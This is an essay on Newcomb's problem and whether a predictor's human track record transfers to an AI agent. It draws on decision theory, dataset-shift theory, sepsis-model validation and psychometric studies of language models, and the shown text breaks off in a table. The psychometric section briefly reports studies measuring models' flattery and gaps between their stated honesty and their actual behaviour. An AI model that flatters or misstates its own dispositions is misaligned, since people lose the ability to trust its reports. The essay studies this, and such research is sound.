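Functional decision theory relies on what Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call subjunctive dependence. Two calculators in different cities show the same answer to the same sum, although neither influences the other, because both compute the same mathematical function. If that function gave a different answer, both would show it. A forecast depends on the subject's choice in this way when the predictor has worked through her decision procedure or something similar enough.

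The functional theorist can apply the rule J > r if she redefines J as the probability that the box would be full if her procedure's output were "one-box", minus the probability that it would be full if the output were "two-box". She ignores any other correlation between forecasts and choices, as a causal theorist does.

This can reverse the ranking of two predictors. Suppose one predictor sorts subjects by a trait unrelated to how they decide, and is right about 95% of one-boxers and 95% of two-boxers. Another runs a crude model of the subject's reasoning and is right about 52% of each group. An evidential theorist one-boxes with either predictor. A functional theorist two-boxes with the first, whose J is zero by her definition. She one-boxes with the second because its J of 0.04 makes one-boxing worth $39,000 more than two-boxing.

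MacAskill objects to this feature. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only whether you are Scottish or English. It isn't running your procedure or anything like it, so the functional theorist must treat its success as a statistical regularity and take both boxes. The same goes for a predictor that knows how you acted in the past, or one that paints a box green because you like green. MacAskill thinks most realistic methods of prediction are like these. If he is right, functional decision theory recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

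MacAskill adds that the functional theorist's verdict will change at an arbitrary point. Suppose a physical condition tends to make people one-box and also, by some mechanism, tends to put money in their boxes. That is a statistical regularity, so the functional theorist two-boxes. Now suppose the mechanism is replaced by an agent who looks for the condition and fills the box when she finds it. She is making predictions, so the functional theorist will presumably want to one-box. MacAskill says one can construct a series of cases between these two, in which whatever links the condition to the money gradually becomes more sophisticated, and at some step a tiny physical change will reverse the advice.

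One reply, which MacAskill credits to Abram Demski, a researcher who works on this family of theories, is to accept the verdict. MacAskill answers that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) develops Demski's reply in detail. On this account, a Scot who one-boxes in front of the nationality predictor is making a mistake, because her choice cannot change her nationality and she would leave with $1,001,000 if she took both boxes. The advice changes along MacAskill's series because the subject's procedure can achieve different things at different points. At the far end the advice changes back, since an agent able to tell whether it is inside the predictor's simulation would one-box in the simulation and two-box in reality.

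That explains why a functional theorist should want to treat predictors differently. The essay's advice for the middle of the series is that a subject facing a perceptive person with a good gut sense should usually two-box, because gut instinct is limited. This is harder to square with the arithmetic, since at the usual stakes even a very limited instinct is enough to favor one-boxing. If the subject's procedure shifts the probability of a full box by just one percentage point, one-boxing is worth $9,000 more on average than two-boxing.

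MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be computing the negative of each answer, or computing the same answers in a different notation. The essay responds by counting two processes as equivalent if some relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one into the other, provided that the agent can find the relabelling and profit from it. An agent that can't find one falls back on causal decision theory. So two agents with the same predictor and the same record could rightly choose differently, because one is better at recognising its own reasoning in the predictor's.

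For the untested AI, the 99% record is less informative on the functional theory than on the evidential one, because it shows how often the predictor was right about people but not how it made its forecasts. Even if the predictor works by modelling how people reason, its forecast depends on the AI's procedure only to the extent that the AI reasons as people do. The AI can allow for its ignorance as the causal theorist did. If it assigns probability q to the forecast depending on its procedure, and assumes the usual hit rates if it does, it should one-box when J > r/q. At the usual stakes, a q of about one in a thousand is again enough.

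### Do the two arguments describe different games?

Wolpert and Benford claim in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that accuracy is irrelevant for a different reason. They think one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions, no matter how good the predictor is.

Their argument starts from the two ways of splitting up the joint probability of a choice and a forecast:

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast given choice) × P(choice)

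P(choice, forecast) = P(choice given forecast) × P(forecast)

For a player called Fearful, the predictor's skill fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and she is free to set the probability of each choice. With a perfect predictor, she does best by making one-boxing certain. For a player called Realist, the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast, and he is free to set the probability of each choice given the forecast. Since he doesn't know the forecast, he sets the same probability whatever it was, and he does best by making two-boxing certain.

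Both formulas are correct, but the two players cannot both have the freedom they assume. Suppose a predictor is 90% accurate and its subject one-boxes half the time. In 100 games, it predicts one-boxing 50 times, and she one-boxes in 45 of those. It predicts two-boxing in the other 50, and she one-boxes in only 5. Her choices therefore vary with the prediction, contrary to Realist's assumption. Wolpert and Benford prove that the same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, unless the subject is certain to make one particular choice. They conclude that the perfect predictor is "a red herring" and that the paradox disappears once the problem specifies which game the subject is playing.

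The clash also follows from the fact that statistical independence is symmetric. If a choice is independent of a forecast, the forecast is independent of the choice. Realist assumes the first, so he must accept the second, which means that J is zero. Fearful assumes that the forecast is accurate, which means that J is above zero. A subject who is still undecided cannot accept both assumptions.

Put this way, the argument shows that the two players conflict at any accuracy above chance, not that accuracy is irrelevant to what they should do. At exactly 50% the conflict disappears, because the forecast is independent of the choice. Just above 50%, where J is positive but smaller than r, the players' assumptions are still incompatible, yet both should take two boxes.

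Realist is also not a very good model of a causal decision theorist. Kment's subject accepts that the forecast is 99% likely to match whatever she does. She two-boxes because her choice has no *causal* influence on the forecast, and she doesn't claim that the two are statistically independent. She would still disagree with an evidential theorist even if they agreed on every probability in the joint distribution.

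### Mixed theories

Few people consistently one-box or two-box when the amounts change, and Nozick used this fact in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). As Schmidtz and Wright explain, someone with absolute confidence in the two-boxing argument would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only $1, while someone with absolute confidence in expected utility would leave the transparent box even if it held nearly $1 million. (With a 99% accurate predictor, an evidential theorist would leave any sum below $980,000.) Nozick concluded that it would be unreasonable to trust either principle completely.

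He proposed to score each act by a weighted sum of its evidential and its causal expected value. Suppose the evidential value has weight w and the causal value has weight 1 − w. On the evidential calculation one-boxing is ahead by MJ − K, and on the causal calculation it is behind by K. The weighted difference is:

w(MJ − K) − (1 − w)K = wMJ − K

So the subject should one-box when J > r/w. If w is 1, this is the evidential rule. As w approaches zero, the required J rises until no predictor could be good enough.

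| Weight w on evidential value | Break-even accuracy, M = $1,000,000 | Break-even accuracy, M = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.05% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50.25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 55% | none |
| 0.001 | 100% | none |

At the usual stakes, someone who gives causal decision theory 99% of the weight should one-box with any predictor that is more than 55% accurate. If the prize is $10,000, she should two-box even with a perfect predictor. The right choice therefore depends on both accuracy and stakes, and an AI with mixed principles would have to estimate its own predictability far more carefully for the smaller prize.

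The same formula applied to a causal theorist who suspects trickery and to a functional theorist who is unsure how the predictor works. In those cases, the discount on J represents the chance that the link between choice and forecast is of the kind that matters to the theory, or the degree to which it is. Nozick's weight instead reflects a lack of confidence in principles of choice, so no amount of information about the boxes would change it.

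Kment also defends a mixture of the evidential and causal values, with weights that depend on how likely the subject thinks it is that facts beyond her influence, such as the past and the laws of nature, already settle which act she will perform. She should use only the evidential values if she is certain that these facts settle her act, and only the causal values if she is certain that they leave it open.

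On this theory, being artificial could matter apart from its effect on the predictor's accuracy. An artificial agent that runs on reliable hardware, with fixed inputs and a fixed random seed, can be almost certain that earlier facts determine its output, so it should choose nearly as an evidential theorist would. A person convinced that her choices are undetermined should two-box, even if the predictor is equally accurate about her.

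### The tickle defence

An evidential theorist can also end up taking both boxes when the predictor is accurate, because her probabilities are conditional on what she knows about herself as well as on her act. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this in 1982 to defend evidential decision theory, in an argument now called the *tickle defence*.

The name comes from a related puzzle. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, so an evidential theorist seems bound to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. But if the gene leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle", she can notice the urge before she decides. Once she takes it into account, lighting a cigarette is no further evidence of the gene or of cancer, so she can smoke.

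In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding tickle is whatever the predictor detected. Suppose people come in two equally common types. Type A subjects one-box 95% of the time and type B 5% of the time. The predictor can recognise only a subject's type, so it fills the box for every A and leaves it empty for every B.

| | One-box | Two-box | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subjects of type A | 950 | 50 | Full |
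| 1,000 subjects of type B | 50 | 950 | Empty |

Of the 1,000 one-boxers, 950 find the box full, and 950 of the 1,000 two-boxers find it empty. Both hit rates are 0.95, so J is 0.90. A subject who knows nothing about her type should value one-boxing at $950,000 and two-boxing at $51,000.

Now suppose she knows she is an A. Her box is full whatever she does, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If she knows she is a B, the figures are $0 and $1,000. J is zero within each type, so an evidential theorist who knows her type takes both boxes. The predictor is still right about 95% of people, but her choice would give her no new evidence about what it did.

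Gallow notes that Eells meant this as a defence of evidential decision theory, because it shows the theory giving the same advice as the causal theory. José Luis Bermúdez draws a different conclusion from a closely related argument. He holds that in realistic cases the subject can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further information about the prediction, so by his definition she isn't facing a Newcomb problem.

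Unless she is certain of her type, her choice still slightly shifts the probability t that she gives to being an A, and with it the probability of a full box.

| Probability of being type A | J for this subject |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.019 |
| 99.99% | 0.0019 |
| 99.999% | 0.0002 |

On the evidential calculation with the usual amounts, she should one-box until she is about 99.995% sure that she is an A, and so that the box is full. Even if she is 99% sure, she should leave the $1,000, because two-boxing would be strong evidence that she was wrong about her type. If the prize is $10,000, about 99.4% certainty is enough for two-boxing. The defence therefore requires her to be almost certain of her type in the version of the problem that philosophers usually discuss.

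### What the predictor knows that the subject doesn't

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, turns this idea into a theorem. In his version, the predictor calculates a probability ω that the subject will one-box, and fills the box with probability ω. The subject's own probability that she will one-box is u. Hoang assumes that she is not certain what she will do, that the predictor starts from the same prior beliefs as she does, and that it has all her data and possibly more. Since she can't see the extra data, she is unsure what ω is. She assigns ω a variance σ², which measures how far she expects the extra data to have moved the predictor away from u.

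He shows that the box is full with probability u + σ²/u if she one-boxes and u − σ²/(1 − u) if she two-boxes. The difference between the two is J:

J = σ²/(u(1 − u))

One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing if and only if J is at least r. The denominator of J measures the subject's uncertainty about her own choice, so J is the share of that uncertainty she expects the predictor to have removed. If she thinks the predictor knows no more about her than she does, σ² is zero and she should two-box whatever the stakes. If she thinks it is nearly omniscient, J is close to 1 and she should one-box unless the two sums are almost equal.

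In the example with two types, Hoang's predictor would assign a probability of 0.95 to an A and 0.05 to a B. For a subject who doesn't know her type, u is 0.5, σ² is 0.2025 and J is 0.81. J is below 0.90 because his predictor sometimes leaves an A's box empty. For a subject who knows her type, J is zero because she has no uncertainty left.

Very little extra knowledge can be enough to favor one-boxing. Suppose a subject considers herself equally likely to take one box or two, and expects the predictor's data to have moved the probability that she takes one box to either 52% or 48%. J is then 0.0016, which is enough at the usual stakes.

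Hoang argues that someone else can know better than the subject what she is about to do. He cites the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's experiments, which suggest that brain activity can reveal some decisions a fraction of a second before people make them. He also observes that large institutions hire outside auditors to find out how their own decisions come about. In his view, both people and organisations have limited access to the systems that produce their decisions.

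An agent's knowledge that it is an AI is a kind of tickle, since it separates the agent from everyone in the predictor's record. If the predictor treats all machines alike, the AI is in the position of a subject who knows her type. The predictor may expect every machine to two-box or every machine to one-box, and the AI may not know which. If the predictor also has no data on how machines choose, the AI's own choice won't help it find out, so J is zero.

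If the predictor detects differences among AIs, an AI needs to know more than that it is an AI to bring J down to zero. Suppose the predictor interviewed the AI and based its forecast on the answers. The AI would have to know both what it answered and what the predictor inferred from those answers. Knowing its answers might be easy, because an AI can keep an exact transcript of the interview. Knowing what the predictor inferred is harder, because the predictor has seen how 10,000 people's answers were related to their choices and the AI hasn't. But this gives the predictor extra knowledge about the AI only if the same pattern holds for AIs.

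Hoang's theorem doesn't settle this case, because neither side has all of the other's data. The predictor has its human record, and the AI has whatever it knows about itself that the interview didn't bring out. Hoang expects that more data on the predictor's side still favours one-boxing and more on the subject's side still favours two-boxing, but he leaves the proof as an open problem. He does prove that the subject should two-box if she has all of the predictor's data and the final random step in filling the box is independent of her choice. An AI with access to the predictor's records and method could be in that position.

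### Replies to the defence

The tickle defence works best against a predictor that relies on something the subject can observe before she decides. A predictor might instead work through her whole deliberation, including the step where she notices the tickle and takes it into account. She then cannot infer the forecast from her inclinations alone, because it also depends on what she does with her knowledge of them. She could be sure of the forecast only by being certain of her choice. But then, as Hoang points out, the probability of a full box given the other choice is undefined, so she cannot compare the two choices. An AI facing a predictor that runs a copy of it would be in this situation.

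A critic can also specify the subject's degrees of belief as part of the problem. Kment stipulates that the subject is 99% confident in the forecast given either choice, and that these are her actual degrees of belief, taking into account everything she knows about herself. J is then 0.98, and she has no need to introspect further. The defence can show that such a subject would be unusual, but not that she should two-box by evidential standards. The stipulation doesn't help the untested AI, because nobody has told it what its degrees of belief should be.

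Finally, the defence can undermine the statistics it relies on. Type A subjects one-box 95% of the time in the example, so most of them evidently don't reason this way. If they all learned their type and accepted the argument, they would all take two boxes. The first 1,000 would get $1,001,000 each, and the predictor would be wrong about all of them. If the predictor updated its records, it would then start leaving the box empty for type A too, and later subjects would get $1,000. The same could happen with an AI model that plays the game in thousands of copies. Each copy that knows its type gains $1,000 by two-boxing, but a developer who could set the policy for all of them in advance would have to consider how it would affect the predictor's later forecasts.

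## Why might a record on humans fail to carry over to an artificial agent?

The untested AI has only the predictor's hit rates for people to go on, and whether those carry over depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. The predictor may use the rate at which people one-box, read outward cues, model human psychology, or run or inspect the procedure by which a subject decides. Each method would need something different to be true of the AI for the record to carry over, and a reader can't tell which method was used from a score of 9,900 correct forecasts out of 10,000.

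### Four ways to earn a record

A predictor that knows only how often people one-box makes the same forecast for everyone. If 90% of people one-box, it always predicts one-boxing, so it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. Its hit rates and its J of zero are therefore the same for AIs as for people. But if only 20% of AIs one-box, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 20%.

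A predictor with a hit rate of 99% on both choices must know more than that. It might know the habits of many small groups if, for example, nearly all retired accountants one-box and nearly all poker players two-box. To keep these hit rates with AIs, the predictor would have to be able to sort them into groups whose habits it also knows, but an AI has no profession or home town. If the predictor puts all AIs into one group, J is zero again.

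A predictor that reads outward cues might use the subject's face, response times or choice of words. Its hit rates on humans carry over to AIs if AI one-boxers show the cue as often as human one-boxers do, and likewise for two-boxers. A predictor that relies on faces has no cue to read in an AI without one. It could still read the AI's words, but the developer may have trained the AI and related models to write in one style, which would hide any differences between them.

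A predictor that models human psychology infers traits such as caution or greed from a subject's answers, then works out what a person with those traits would do. This works on an AI only if its answers reveal the same traits and those traits lead to the same choice. Either condition can fail on its own. An AI may call itself cautious because people do, without being cautious, or it may be cautious but have no fear of regretting an empty box. The method may also fail only partly, because an AI that learned from human writing may share some of people's reasons for one-boxing and lack others.

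A predictor that runs or inspects the decision procedure can work even if the AI doesn't resemble people, but it needs access to the AI's procedure, a method that can execute or read it, and the inputs the AI will receive when it chooses. A brain scanner fails because the AI has no brain to scan. A predictor that copies the AI but gives the copy a different prompt may get a different answer. If the method breaks down and the organisers leave every box empty, J is zero. Where the method works, though, a program may be easier to copy than a person.

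### Three ways populations can differ

Statisticians call it *dataset shift* when the cases a predictor is applied to differ from the cases it learned from. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, divides dataset shift into several kinds according to which probabilities stay the same. In the following table, X is the cue and Y is the choice.

| What changes | What stays the same | Statistical name | Is J intact? |
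|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of choices, P(Y) | How often one-boxers and two-boxers show the cue, P(X given Y) | Prior probability shift | Yes |
| The cues, P(X) | How often subjects with a given cue one-box, P(Y given X) | Covariate shift | Not in general |
| The link from cue to choice, P(Y given X) | Sometimes P(X) or P(Y) | Concept shift | Not in general |

A change in the mix does not change J, just as a medical test's hit rates stay the same when a disease becomes more common. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which a patient with certain symptoms becomes more likely to have the disease, although the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

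The same survey gives an example of a change in the link. After 2020, doctors might label certain patchy patterns in a chest X-ray as COVID-19 instead of bacterial pneumonia. After a change like this, J can take any value, even a negative one if the cue now accompanies the opposite choice.

A change in the cues can reduce J to zero even if everything the predictor learned about each cue is still true. Suppose the 99% predictor relies only on whether subjects restate the rules before answering the first question, and expects those who do to one-box.

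| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people who restate the rules | 4,950 | 50 |
| 5,000 people who don't | 50 | 4,950 |

Both hit rates are 0.99 for people, so J is 0.98. Suppose the predictor then judges 10,000 AIs, all of which restate the rules because their developers trained them to confirm instructions. Suppose also that AIs that restate the rules one-box as often as people who do, so 9,900 one-box and 100 two-box. It predicts that all of them will one-box. The predictor's hit rate is then 1 for one-boxers and 0 for two-boxers, so J is zero.

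Every opaque box is full, so an AI that followed evidential decision theory and used the human hit rates would give up $1,000 and gain nothing. The predictor's overall accuracy on the AIs is still 99%, so anyone who checked only that figure would wrongly conclude that the record had carried over.

*Shift Happens* warns that a classifier may under-perform after a change in the cues unless it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule using the same cues would make fewer mistakes. The predictor here is Bayes-optimal in both populations, but a predictor can make the fewest possible mistakes and still have a J of zero.

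If a few AIs didn't restate the rules, much of J would be restored. J would be 0.50 if 99% of AIs restated them, and 0.09 if 99.9% did. At the usual stakes, an evidential theorist who didn't know her own cue should one-box as long as at least about one AI in 100,000 failed to restate the rules. With a prize of $10,000, she should two-box if 99.9% restated them.

The organisers could interview AIs without offering them boxes to see how common the cue is, but this would not be enough to find J. Suppose 98% of AIs restate the rules. One possibility is that one-boxing and two-boxing AIs do so at the same rates as their human counterparts, and 99% of AIs one-box. J is then 0.98. Another is that AIs restate the rules for their own reasons, but the cue predicts their choices just as it does for humans. In that case 97% one-box and J is 0.67. The interview results would be the same either way. *Invariance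 assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish a change in the mix from a change in the cues.

Several things may change at once when a predictor's subjects are AIs instead of people. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which tests methods for estimating how common a class is, excludes cases in which all the relevant distributions change, because the problem would then be "essentially unlearnable".

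### A limit on the error, with an unknown term

Learning theorists have tried to say how badly a rule learned on one population can do on another. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In the present case, their result says that the predictor's error rate on AIs is at most its error rate on people, plus a measure of how different the two populations look, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both. In symbols:

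ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the predictor's rule, S is the source population (people) and T is the target population (AIs). A further term accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence d depends on the class of rules H that the predictor could have used. Any two rules in H give different forecasts for some share of people and some share of AIs, and d is twice the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of rules. Estimating d requires interviews with people and AIs but no record of their choices. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart, so if the transcripts of people and AIs are easy to distinguish, the estimate will be discouragingly large.

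The last term is the lowest total error that any one rule in H could achieve on the two populations:

λ = min over h of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

When every AI restates the rules, the error on people is 0.01, d is 1 and λ is 0.02. The theorem then guarantees only that the predictor is wrong about at most 53% of AIs, although it is wrong about 1%. Such loose bounds are common. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was by itself well above one half. Errors were larger for more distant products, as the theorem suggests, even where the bound was too loose to be useful.

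Nobody can estimate λ from interviews, because ε_T depends on what the AIs choose. Suppose that half of all AIs restate the rules, just as half of people do, but that 99% of those AIs two-box and 99% of the others one-box. The interviews match perfectly, so d is zero, but the predictor is wrong about 99% of AIs. For every rule that uses this cue, the error rates on people and on AIs add up to 1, so λ is 1. To discover this, someone would have to let some AIs choose and record the results. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough such data to measure λ accurately, there would be no need to borrow a rule from another population.

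The paper's own experiment leaves out λ, because a rule that counts words of praise probably works for both books and kitchenware. Leaving it out for an AI assumes that one rule can predict both people and AIs well, which is much of what the AI wants to know. Even a small error would not guarantee a useful J, because the theorem limits only the overall error. For the AIs that all restate the rules, for example, the predictor has an error of 1% but a J of zero.

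### When causal knowledge licenses a transfer

To justify carrying a result from one population to another, one has to know why they differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, turned this idea into a formal theory of *transportability*. They begin with a treatment that researchers have tested in Los Angeles, with separate results for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at any given age in both cities, the researchers can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

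effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

Now suppose that they recorded language skill instead of age, that skill matters only as a sign of age, and that the distribution of skill differs between the cities. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would be a mistake. If the ages differ, the average needs adjusting. We can't tell from the skill figures alone which formula is correct, because that depends on what caused the difference in skill.

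Pearl and Bareinboim represent such knowledge in a *selection diagram*, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect and a marker on every variable whose mechanism might differ in the new population. To leave a variable unmarked is to assume that the same mechanism is at work in both populations. A result is transportable if these assumptions and the available data determine a unique value for it in the new population. Their formal definition is about causal effects, such as Sjölander's Δ, the effect that changing how people decide would have on the forecasts. J is a correlation, but the same reasoning shows which of its components can be carried over.

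For Newcomb's problem, one could draw arrows from the subject's way of deciding to her choice and to her cues, and from the cues to the forecast. The last arrow represents how the predictor works, so it is the same for people and AIs. If the only marker is on the way of deciding, AIs differ from people only in how common each way is, and reweighting works. In the earlier example, where the two types are equally common among people, J would fall from 0.90 among people to 0.67 among AIs if 90% of AIs were of type A, the likely one-boxers.

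That calculation assumes that a type A machine shows the predictor the same cues as a type A person and one-boxes as often. The first assumption fails if a developer trains all its models to sound alike, which calls for a marker on the cues. The second fails if an AI has motives that no human type has, which calls for a marker on the choice. Restating the rules, like language skill in the medical example, is a sign of something else, and in an AI it could be a sign of something different than in a person.

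If every variable has a marker, the two populations share no known mechanism, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that no information can then pass between them. They also complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Anyone who applies the 99% record to an AI makes such assumptions, even without drawing the diagram.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

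Medical researchers have long seen predictors do well where they were built and worse elsewhere. They call testing a predictor in new places *external validation*. A well-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

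The usual score for such a model, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 50%. The company's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%. Researchers at Michigan Medicine found 63% in nearly 40,000 hospitalisations there from 2018 and 2019, as reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

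Part of this gap came from a disagreement about how to define the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. People could similarly disagree about which choice to count when an AI settles on one box in its written reasoning and then takes two.

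The model also seems to have relied on doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, which show up in the records when they order blood cultures and antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 adult patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A Newcomb predictor could likewise owe its record to somebody who judges people well, such as an interviewer whose manner changes when she expects a subject to two-box. That record would not carry over to AIs if the interviewer could not tell what they would choose.

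Hospitals also differ in their patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher rate of sepsis alone would not change the hit rates, so something else must have differed. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, which would mean that the cues shown by healthy and septic patients differ between hospitals.

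*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model gave an alert within the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of sepsis cases and gave no alert in 95.3% of visits without sepsis, so J is 0.10. Its overall accuracy was 93%, but a model that never gave an alert would have been 97% accurate.

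Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same systems. Even after tuning, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's cut-off could catch a very different share of its own cases.

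The remedy was to tune the model on local data, and there are none for the AI in Newcomb's problem. An untuned version can still do well. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that one used at three hospitals around Boston had an AUC of 0.86 when judged on each patient's highest relevant score, but only 0.62 when every forecast was judged separately. It also reports that AUCs in earlier outside tests of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

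These results suggest that a predictor usually loses some of its J, and occasionally all of it, when it is used in a new setting. Even the J of 0.10 in Houston would justify one-boxing at the usual stakes. But all the patients were human, with the same organs and much the same response to infection. AIs differ from people much more than one hospital's patients differ from another's, so the sepsis results are better evidence that a record can fail to carry over than of how much J a predictor would keep with AIs.

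### Personality questionnaires and language models

Researchers have tested more directly whether methods for reading people work on AI by giving language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure human personality. These tests most often cover the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A predictor that models human psychology would depend on similar methods.

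A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* across two groups if people with the same level of a trait answer in the same way whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express this as

P(answers given trait level and group) = P(answers given trait level)

and argue that, without it, scores from the two groups are not comparable. They illustrate this with the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure openness. In a sample of 470 people, openness explained about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, it explained about 6%, and neuroticism explained nearly as much. This was a 2023 model, and the variation came from repeated runs of one system rather than from differences between systems, so the comparison with 470 different people is imperfect.

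In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, and it was associated with how far a model attributes conscious experience to itself. A predictor that used such questionnaires to measure caution or trust might largely be measuring this self-attribution instead.

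Many questionnaires pair opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am reserved", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites correlations between the opposing scales of −0.69 to −0.82 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. It also cites estimates that response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement, explains 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in models'. An interviewer could therefore get opposite readings of the same AI by reversing the questions. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) similarly found that four models were generally less consistent than people when the researchers reworded the scales.

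Some language models do reproduce the human pattern when they are set up to answer like people. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) trained two models to answer as simulated survey respondents, then tested them on a questionnaire they had not seen. The structure of their answers had a congruence of about 0.80 with the human structure, where 1 is a perfect match. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that models imitating particular people grouped Big Five statements into the expected five clusters.

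But a predictor has to forecast what the AI does, and answers that fit together may still be a poor guide to that. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire from habits typical of language models, such as refusing too readily, rather than from human traits. The answers formed five reliable factors. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, the average correlation between their ratings and the models' own answers was only 0.09. The exception was verbosity, at 0.40.

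Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on risk-taking, flattery, honesty and implicit bias. Of 88 correlations between Big Five scores and behaviour, three were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Such correlations rarely exceed 0.20 in people either, which makes this failure less striking. Answers to questions about the specific behaviour correlated with it much more strongly. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for the three tasks other than implicit bias, which is within the range for people.

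To convert these correlations to J, suppose that answers and behaviour follow a joint bell curve and that the predictor splits each at its midpoint. A correlation of 0.40 then gives hit rates of about 63% and a J of 0.26. Contreras's 0.09 gives about 53% and a J of 0.06, which would still be ample at the usual stakes if it were reliable. But his 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.18, so the true correlation could be zero or negative.

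The sign of the correlation can also vary between models. Across the tasks, Kocielnik and colleagues found an average correlation of +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from the same developer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation on the honesty task was −0.73, so a predictor that took the model's stated attitude at face value would have done much worse than chance.

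A Newcomb predictor might well interview the AI in one conversation and offer it the boxes in another. When Kocielnik and colleagues separated the questions from the task in this way, the relationship between the models' answers and their behaviour disappeared for flattery, which depends heavily on the immediate context. It remained for implicit bias, which training seems to have fixed more firmly. Giving the models a human persona made their answers more consistent between conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

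## Do AI models choose differently from people when they are predicted?

Questionnaires measure an AI's choices only indirectly. A more direct method is to give people and AI models Newcomb's problem and compare their choices. Researchers have tested the two groups separately, with different stakes and wording, so the comparison is rough.

### People who believe an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the main task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled Box B accordingly. Others read that a random device had filled it. Nobody learned how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions. In the first study, the program put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group, so taking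 both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

| Study | AI prediction | Random device or no prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes | 41.0% one-boxed | 26.0% | – |
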